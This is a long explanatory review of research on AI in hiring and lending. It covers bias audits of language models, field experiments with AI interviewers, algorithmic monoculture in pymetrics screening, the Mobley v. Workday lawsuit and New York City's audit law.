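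Another audit of GPT-3.5-turbo found the opposite gender bias. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes how An, Huang, Lin and Tai used five models, all now superseded, to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5-turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. Comparing applicants only by race would have missed most of these differences, because the higher scores for Black women and lower scores for Black men nearly cancel out.

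The result can also depend on which decision the researcher asks for. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 real résumés to seven models from the GPT-4 era and earlier. Overall, the models agreed to hire women about 14 percent more often than otherwise identical men, but most offered women slightly lower pay. Asking a model to explain its answer made it 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire any given applicant.

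Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the recruitment company Recruit, varied the job advertisement as well as the applicant in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They asked six small models to rate how well a job suited a candidate. Women's ratings fell when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and partly recovered with words such as "supportive". However, the two kinds of advertisement were also for different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator.

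The race experiment is easier to interpret because it kept the job title fixed. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings of non-white candidates, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. On this scale, 0 means neither set of ratings tends to be higher, and 1 means every rating in one set is higher than every rating in the other. The effects are large, but the prompts explicitly stated the candidate's race, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that this label was the main cause. A résumé processed by recruiters' software would rarely include such a label.

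The strongest evidence against a general pattern comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), in which the researchers fixed their main prediction in advance. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, using 12 basic profiles in each field and 40 pairs of first and last names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applicants.

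This design gave 36 planned comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each against white applicants, and women against men, in three fields and three formats. Chance alone would make about two of these statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so researchers apply a stricter standard, which none of the 36 met.

The yes-or-no hiring test comes closest to repeating the one by Gao and colleagues. The gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out an average gap of more than about half a point. Eight of the models Gao and colleagues tested had gaps of 0.6 to 3 points in one direction or the other, but only Qwen3.5-397B appears in both studies. The applicants may also explain part of the difference, because a name can change a decision only when the candidate is close to the cut-off, and the 12 profiles may include few such candidates.

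These results don't establish that the models are fair. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but not for lending or triage. They also found that being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as their best estimate of any effect of race or gender. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, this could disadvantage people whose surnames come late in the alphabet.

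One of their own checks shows how a scheduling error can distort an audit. When they reworded the instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the error had paired Black names with weaker applications. The difference fell to 0.01 once they compared the same applications.

### Mortgages

Audits of loan decisions have also found large gaps in older models and little or none in some newer tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications, changed the applicant's race and credit score, and asked eight models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In their main tests, with GPT-4 Turbo, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's for the same chance of approval. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage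 points higher for Black applicants, which would add about $1,050 in interest in the first year of a $300,000 loan.

The approval gap was widest for applicants with low credit scores, at 13.3 points, compared with 8.5 points for those with average scores. The main tests stated the applicant's race, but gaps also appeared when only a name or city suggested it. In the records of actual loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so a lender that followed the model would probably have lost money by overcharging or refusing good customers.

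When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell to 0.14 points. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that racial gaps in recommended interest rates are generally smaller when the prompt includes details about the loan, such as its size relative to the home's value.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that were identical except that one applicant had a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. The model approved about 27 percent of each group. In 22 pairs it approved only one of the two applicants, the white-named one in 12 pairs and the Black-named one in 10.

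Bowen and colleagues did not expect lenders to use general-purpose models directly for underwriting. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *MortarBench* that firms have since begun using AI agents alongside human loan officers. They tested models on processing mortgage applications and found a systematic bias in how the models judged whether applicants with non-English names were foreign. A test that compares only Black and white American names would not detect this bias.

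### What a name tells a model

An audit that uses names can find racial bias only if the model connects the names with a race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) checked this by asking three models to guess a user's race. When the user had a distinctively Black name, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black only 9 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the list of names. Llama-3.1-8B did so 5 to 11 percent of the time. A model that treats two names equally may therefore not have connected them with different races.

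Tonneau and colleagues also sent the models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law, signalling race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals showed clear biases in opposite directions. A researcher who relied on one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of signals about a third of the time. Names usually showed little or no gap, and dialect often produced a different result from the other signals.

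The users in this experiment were asking for advice, so the results may not carry over to hiring. But real résumés and cover letters also contain more than a name, such as a historically Black college, a church group or a turn of phrase. The name-only audits hold all of that constant, so they can't detect whether a model prefers résumés that another model helped to write.

### From a model's yes to a job

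Readers can infer little about employment from even an accurate callback gap without further assumptions. If every employer used Llama-3.1-8B exactly as Gao and colleagues did, and one phone interview in ten led to a job, a Black-named applicant would need about 23 applications on average to be hired, and a white-named applicant about 25. At the contact rates that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers, and with the same one-in-ten chance, they would need about 43 and 40 respectively. These estimates assume that later interviewers treat everyone alike and that employers never run out of vacancies.

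The second assumption is especially doubtful. A model that approves 91 percent of candidates is of little use to a recruiter who has time for only 30 people. The recruiter would need a ranking or a stricter cut-off, and the gap could then be wider, narrower or reversed. Gao and colleagues also didn't give their models the job's duties and requirements, which a real screening tool would normally have, and the models answered without reasoning. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models, a small advantage for Black names in hiring scores shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was a limited, exploratory check.

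Some researchers have gone much further than this evidence allows. VoxDev reports an estimate that the biases of GPT-3.5-turbo could affect about 150,000 Black men and 820,000 white women in the United States. The calculation starts from a cut-off score of 80 out of 100, at which a Black man's chance of advancing falls by 1.4 percentage points. The figure of 150,000 would hold only if employers across the country used the same model with a similar cut-off and acted on its scores.

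In all these tests, researchers questioned the language models directly. No employer took part, and the researchers did not test commercial products such as the screening software over which Workday faces a class action. The tests also left out recruiters, who might correct a biased recommendation or accept it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the advice up to 90 percent of the time.

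## Field experiments that put AI into real hiring

Audits with fictitious applicants show only how the software responds. To learn whether anyone gets a job, researchers have to persuade an employer or recruitment firm to assign real applicants at random. A few have done so, mostly to test AI interviews.

### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines paying about $280 to $435 a month. It judged 67,056 eligible and randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

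The AI interviewed applicants by phone, identified itself as an AI, and followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, shift work and past jobs. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
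|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviewer led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report 12 percent more offers, more job starts, higher retention and no fall in the productivity of the people hired. PSG's clients therefore don't seem to have gained the extra staff by hiring less productive people.

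The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to stay. In both groups, about 82 percent of those who started were still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6 percent retention advantage among candidates who accepted an offer and started the job, but in the paper that comparison covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

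Jabarian and Henkel think offers rose because the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters. Offers may also have risen because the AI cut fewer interviews short over unmet requirements, such as living close enough. In the transcripts, recruiters did this in about a quarter of their interviews and the AI in about 7 percent. Some applicants whom a recruiter would have cut off may have finished the AI interview and received an offer. The interview scores fit this explanation, since AI-interviewed applicants got more middling scores and fewer low ones, but no more high ones. However, recruiters graded their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, so they may have graded the two differently.

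The average applicant gained, and so did PSG's clients, but it's less clear that PSG saved money. Recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted, and the median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor. At $3.03, the AI would never pay for itself in the Philippines, though it would in a high-wage country.

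These results are averages over all applicants, so they don't show whether women or poorer applicants gained more than others. In a survey, 3.3 percent of AI-interviewed applicants said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a person. Only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey, and fewer than 90 people reported discrimination.

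### What an applicant's choice reveals

Of the applicants who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. They scored slightly lower than those who picked a human, averaging 3.14 versus 3.37 on a six-point English test and 47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 on reasoning. A firm that noticed this could treat the choice as a sign of ability.

In a follow-up paper, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the experiment's data to model the consequences of letting applicants choose their interviewer. In the model, if the firm ignores the choice when hiring, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better. More of them are hired, including some poor matches, which leaves the firm worse off. If the firm uses the choice without telling applicants, it hires more accurately, which helps high-ability applicants and harms low-ability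 ones. If everyone knows that the choice counts, the firm and high-ability applicants gain slightly, but low-ability applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

These predictions come from a model, and the experiment did not test them by comparing randomised groups. For the three quarters of applications that came in remotely, recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. In the model, weaker applicants lose only when the firm uses their choice against them, so an employer could offer the choice and hide it from whoever makes the decision. Its hiring would then be less accurate than if it used that information.

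### Recorded interviews and automated scores

Many employers use a cheaper format in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real US jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Of those asked to attend a live Zoom interview, 68 percent took part, although this group had only 94 people. Of those asked to record an interview, 40 percent completed it.

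Having to record an interview put applicants off much more than the AI did. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would assess their recording and others that people would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower in the AI groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. In a separate survey experiment, 606 people with suitable skills rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones. They also guessed that the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants to a recorded interview, compared with 21 percent for a live one, which made their own chances look worse.

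AI may matter more at other stages of hiring. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, people were about a quarter less likely to participate when told that AI would match them with employers.

Women and men were equally likely to continue when there was no interview, but women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded one. The extra drop for women was about 7 points, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Well-qualified applicants dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else, so employers can't assume that the recorded format removes only weak candidates. Among applicants whose résumés scored in the top tenth, 92 percent continued when there was no interview and 44 percent completed a recorded one.

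Avery and colleagues compared the scores that four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately gave to the same 1,019 completed interviews. The tool used only the transcripts, and its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. On a common scale, the AI rated women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did and men 0.15 lower. It rated applicants from under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black or Hispanic, 0.21 higher. If a shortlist were based on the AI scores instead of the recruiters' scores, the share of women on it would be over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority applicants over 7 points higher.

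The researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later to see which scores were more accurate. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or role, who had moved out of unemployment and who held a senior position. The recruiters' scores also shifted with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected how they judged the rest.

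The LinkedIn data show success with any employer, not how well someone would have done the advertised job. Part of the AI's advantage could also be circular. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform, so an applicant with a high score might have found work because other employers used the same tool.

An employer that adopted both technologies would lose some women at the recording stage and shortlist more of those who remained. The experiment does not show how many women would end up with jobs.

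### AI interviews for software engineers

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a spoken AI interview made by micro1, a recruitment platform that two of the researchers are affiliated with. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a coding task. The software then rates each of the candidate's skills in a report for recruiters.

In their first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 completed the interview. Aka and colleagues randomly divided those 1,108 between recruiters who saw the AI's report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and a computer-generated match score. A hiring manager who didn't know which group of recruiters had chosen each candidate then interviewed the shortlist. In the final decision, the manager passed 46 percent of the candidates chosen with the report and 29 percent of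 those chosen without it. The samples were small, so the margin of error on that 17-point difference runs from about 1 point to 34.

The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to the usual process or to one that began with the AI interview. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher among finalists from the AI process, but here the margin of error includes zero.

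Both results measure the quality of the shortlist, which matters most to the employer. A manager can hold only so many final interviews, so a better shortlist replaces some applicants with others. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker résumés and stronger demonstrated skills. This helps capable beginners with little to put on a résumé, at the expense of applicants whose résumés overstate their abilities. In the second experiment, about 21 percent of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill and received the lowest possible rating for it. An expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgements on whether a candidate had shown any proficiency.

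Older records from the platform also suggest that the AI report is most useful for judging junior candidates. Aka and colleagues measured how often a prediction model ranked a candidate who later passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the AI report to the model raised this rate from 62 to 79 percent for junior candidates and from 78 to 86 percent for others.

Collecting this information takes applicants' time. The 1,108 people in the first experiment spent a total of between 550 and 740 hours talking to the software, and most of them did not get a job from it. About three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview in each experiment never completed it.

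Five months after the second experiment, Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn to see whether the applicants they had sent to the AI interview had new jobs. Of those on the shortlist, 41 percent listed one, compared with 23 percent of those who had passed the interview, 21 percent of those who had failed it and 16 percent of those who had never completed it. Because passing made so little difference, they think completing the interview is mainly a sign of how keen someone is to find work.

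We can't tell from these figures whether the AI process helped anyone get a job, because the people who completed the interview differed from those who didn't. To find out, researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to the AI process, including the dropouts, with everyone assigned to the usual process.

### Help with writing an application

The largest experiment on applicants' own use of AI is *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), in which Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton studied nearly half a million people on an online labour market. They randomly gave some jobseekers software that suggested improvements to the writing in their résumés, and employers hired as usual. Jobseekers with the software were 8 percent more likely to be hired, and there was no sign that employers were less satisfied with them. The researchers argue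 that clearer writing makes it easier for employers to see what someone can do.

That argument is weaker if employers treat good writing as evidence of ability or effort, because anyone can now produce it with a language model. *Labor market signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of a cover-letter tool's rollout on a freelancing platform, also found the largest improvement among less skilled writers. It warns that employers may turn to evidence that is harder to fake, which could favour established workers over newcomers.

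In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert model a market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. In this model, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Weaker applicants gain largely by taking jobs that stronger applicants would otherwise have got.

### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

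Economists call this displacement, and an ordinary experiment can miss it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs in a town, and researchers give half of them a writing tool. The invented figures below show two possible results.

| | Hired with the tool | Hired without it | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | – | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 |
| Half have it, and vacancies are fixed | 55 of 500 (11%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 100 |
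| Half have it, and employers hire more people | 61 of 500 (12.2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 111 |

In both cases, people with the tool are 22 percent more likely to be hired than those without it, which is what a standard experiment would measure. But when vacancies are fixed, the tool only moves five jobs from one half of the applicants to the other. If everyone then got the tool, the hiring rate in both halves would return to 10 percent.

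To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know how people without the tool would have fared if nobody had it. They could randomly vary the share of applicants who get the tool in each town, giving it to nobody in some towns. If people without the tool do worse where more of their rivals have it, displacement is the likely cause. The researchers would also have to count all the jobs filled and follow the rejected applicants, preferably through payroll or tax records, since many workers never update a LinkedIn profile. Such an experiment needs many separate labour markets, so it would cost far more than one inside a single company.

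Displacement is probably a smaller problem in the PSG experiment than in most. Jabarian and Henkel explain that PSG's clients needed staff continuously, so recruiters judged whether each applicant was good enough instead of picking the best few for a fixed number of places. An extra offer to one person did not automatically mean one fewer for someone else. But the recruiting sites had general monthly hiring targets, and good applicants often applied to several recruitment firms at once. Some of the extra people PSG placed might have found similar work through a competitor, in which case total employment would have risen by less than PSG's own hiring.

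The micro1 experiments are closer to the case with fixed vacancies. Even there, moving a job to another applicant benefits the employer if that person is better at the work, and may make opportunities more equal if that person had been shut out because of a thin résumé. The experiments did not record what happened to the applicants who lost their places on the shortlist.

### Few firms and short follow-ups

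The interview experiments come from one recruitment company in the Philippines, one interview platform used in the United States and one start-up's hiring system. They cover only call-centre work and a few technology jobs. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. Aka and colleagues say their results are likely to be near the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve, because they studied junior technical jobs, where these interviews add the most information.

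The companies also chose to take part. A firm that suspects its software works badly has little reason to let economists test it, so the published effects may be larger than a typical employer would see. PSG had no role in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's Chief AI Economist.

None of the interview experiments reports what applicants earned. The 2025 version of the PSG study followed workers for one month, in an industry where up to 60 percent may leave within a year. Eightfold AI's *Hiring heroes* reports that the study found a retention gain of 16 to 18 percent lasting up to four months, but Eightfold sells its own AI interviewer. Even four months is too short to show whether a hire leads to higher pay or a better next job.

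The experiments also do not support letting software make the final decision. Human recruiters decided on every offer at PSG, and a human manager made the final decision in the micro1 trials. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) examined 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none that shows fully automated final decisions are safe.

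## Records from hiring systems in use

The interview experiments ran for a few months at companies that had agreed to take part. A hiring vendor's records can cover years of decisions about real applicants at hundreds of employers. But nobody assigned those applicants at random, so it is hard to tell how they would have fared under another system. Vendors also rarely let outsiders see their records. One exception is pymetrics, which screened jobseekers with online games.

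Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from warehouse labourers to financial analysts. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not veto their findings.

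### From games to a recommendation

Each applicant played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

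On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. Employers made the final decision, but a typical position drew 2,404 applications. Bommasani and colleagues therefore assume that recruiters seldom looked at applicants the model did not recommend, and they count those applications as rejected.

Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Someone who played badly while distracted one evening would be judged on the same results when applying to any pymetrics client during that time.

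### How pooled figures hide adverse impact

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people, 56.8 percent from Hispanic people, 53.3 percent from Asian people and 52.5 percent from Black people. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had reported a similar result earlier, and the company tried to remove bias from every model it built.

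However, the federal guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on race (10.62 percent). An invented example with two positions shows how both results can be true.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
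| Analyst | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse worker | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.83 |

The analyst model clearly fails the test, but the pooled figures pass because the warehouse model treats both groups alike. That equal treatment does not help Black applicants for the analyst job.

Pooling results across jobs can also produce a gap between groups that exists in no single job. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80 percent of applicants from every group, and the model for another recommends 30 percent. If most white applicants apply for the first job and most Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates will differ widely even though each model recommends both groups at the same rate.

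About 26 percent of all applications from Black people went to the 82 positions where they faced adverse impact. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. Asian applicants faced adverse impact in only 47 positions, but they applied in much larger numbers, and their shortfall was 29,320 applications. White applicants faced adverse impact in four positions, women in 17 and men in one.

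Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of positions they tested. Their method should keep false alarms to about 5 percent of flagged positions, or roughly four of the 82. Without the correction, the count for Black applicants rises to 136.

A bigger problem is that about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues think the true number of affected applications is higher, because they could count only people who reported their race, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. But people who disclose their race may differ from those who don't, so the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force.

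Adverse impact does not by itself make a model unlawful. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they couldn't check whether the games picked better workers. They also couldn't compare the models with recruiters judging the same people, who might have produced wider or narrower gaps.

### Rejected everywhere

Theories of algorithmic monoculture predict that when employers share a vendor, some applicants will receive no recommendations, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent, or about 3,600 people, received none. Among those who applied to exactly ten, the figure was 4 percent. This is the study's best-known result on systemic rejection, but it represents only about 21 of 522 people. About 84 percent of applicants applied to just one position.

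If every position independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, as would one in 6,100 of those who applied to ten. Real positions differ in how selective they are, so the researchers calculated each person's chance of being rejected everywhere from the rejection rates of the jobs they had applied for. More people were rejected everywhere than this calculation predicted, whatever the number of applications.

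In a few cases, the reason was that employers used the same model. Different employers shared 42 of the models, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model would get exactly the same score from both, but few people did. More often, separate models probably gave similar weight to the same stored game results.

Another possible explanation is that some applicants are a poor fit for most of the jobs they try, so ten recruiters working independently would also reject them more often than chance predicts. As a check, Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the correspondence audit by Kline and colleagues, in which the share of applicants rejected by every employer matched the rate expected from independent decisions. But Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so none were consistently weak. The comparison therefore can't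 separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

The researchers reran 495 hiring models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 people. Nobody can rerun a human recruiter's decisions in this way. Each person received at least 52 recommendations, so some of those rejected everywhere they applied had applied to the wrong jobs.

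Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models linked to their real applications by at least one shared applicant, an average of 145 models, and drew a number of these at random. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. An application that passes the screening may still not be read by a recruiter.

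The records contain recommendations but no data on hiring, wages or unemployment. An applicant whom every pymetrics model rejected could have found work the next week at a company that used another method.

### An algorithm that takes chances

The pymetrics models learned from people employers had already hired, an approach that can favour similar candidates. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested an alternative on a large American company's records of applicants for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs.

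They built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both estimate the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. The conventional algorithm picks the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus when an estimate is uncertain, because interviewing an unfamiliar kind of candidate gives the company information it can use in later selections.

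For example, suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of past interviewees, and the model puts her chance of being hired at 20 percent, give or take 3 points. Another has an unusual background, and her estimate is 18 percent, give or take 10. The conventional algorithm selects the first applicant for an interview. The exploring algorithm compares the tops of the two ranges, 23 and 28 percent, and selects the second. If applicants like her are repeatedly interviewed but not hired, their estimates fall, the range narrows and the algorithm stops selecting them.

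| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's screeners | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose candidates who were far more likely to be hired, and both chose more women. But the conventional algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic candidates chosen by more than half, while the exploring one more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm used some interviews to gather information, which may be why its hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the conventional one's.

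The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms would have picked. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' results from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This is reasonable here, since the screeners had little information beyond the résumé.

Li and colleagues also used a natural experiment in which the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. Some screeners were more lenient than others, so whether a borderline applicant got an interview depended on luck. Among these applicants, those whom the exploring algorithm rated highly did better and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

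The exploring algorithm raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees even when Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data. This result matters in the United States, where reserving interviews by race invites legal challenges.

The company did not use either algorithm, so these results come from replaying old decisions. Candidates counted as "hired" only if the company's interviewers liked them, and those interviewers may have been prejudiced. For a small group of employees with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to good ratings and promotions than the scores of a model that imitated the screeners. Li and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

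### Mobley v. Workday

Companies agreed to both of those studies, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records. The most prominent American case about hiring software concerns Workday, whose products employers use to manage job applications.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them turned him down, in some cases within hours. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and that Workday trains them on employers' existing workforces. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom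 to reject.

No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled on which claims can go ahead and who can join them. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact, which does not require intent.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar at this stage as low. Mobley only had to allege that one common practice, Workday's use of AI recommendations, had affected everyone in the group. Under the order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday could ask the court to break up the group once more evidence was available.

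Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, though she dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim. In June she refused to dismiss the California claims still in dispute, ruling that Workday's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

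Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a company seeking dismissal argues that it should win even if everything in the complaint is true. A judge who refuses to dismiss the case has not found that any of it is true, though news coverage often treats such rulings as if the company had lost on the facts.

Since September, the arguments have relied more on evidence. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They cited a Workday witness who said that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an average applicant would be very unlikely to get 100 rejections in a row. But applicants vary, and among millions of them some would have such a run even without bias.

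Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, opposing the class action and asking Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on.

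Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and that the expert would not give an opinion on causation. If so, the case has not yet produced the basic comparison for age that Bommasani and colleagues made for race.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because most applications end that way and people who join a lawsuit over rejections are not a representative sample. A useful test would compare success rates by age across all applicants, with and without the features. Lin will hear both the request for a class action and the motion to break up the collective on March 9, 2027.

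### New York's audit law

New York City requires employers to publish some of this information without a lawsuit. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has covered automated tools that substantially help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer's main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), are to have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, much as the four-fifths test does. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

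The law has two large gaps. First, under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and one that says its recruiters only consult a ranking doesn't have to publish anything. Second, Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and that its worked example appears to combine all the data. An audit that pooled data this way could report the reassuring overall ratio for pymetrics and miss all 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants.

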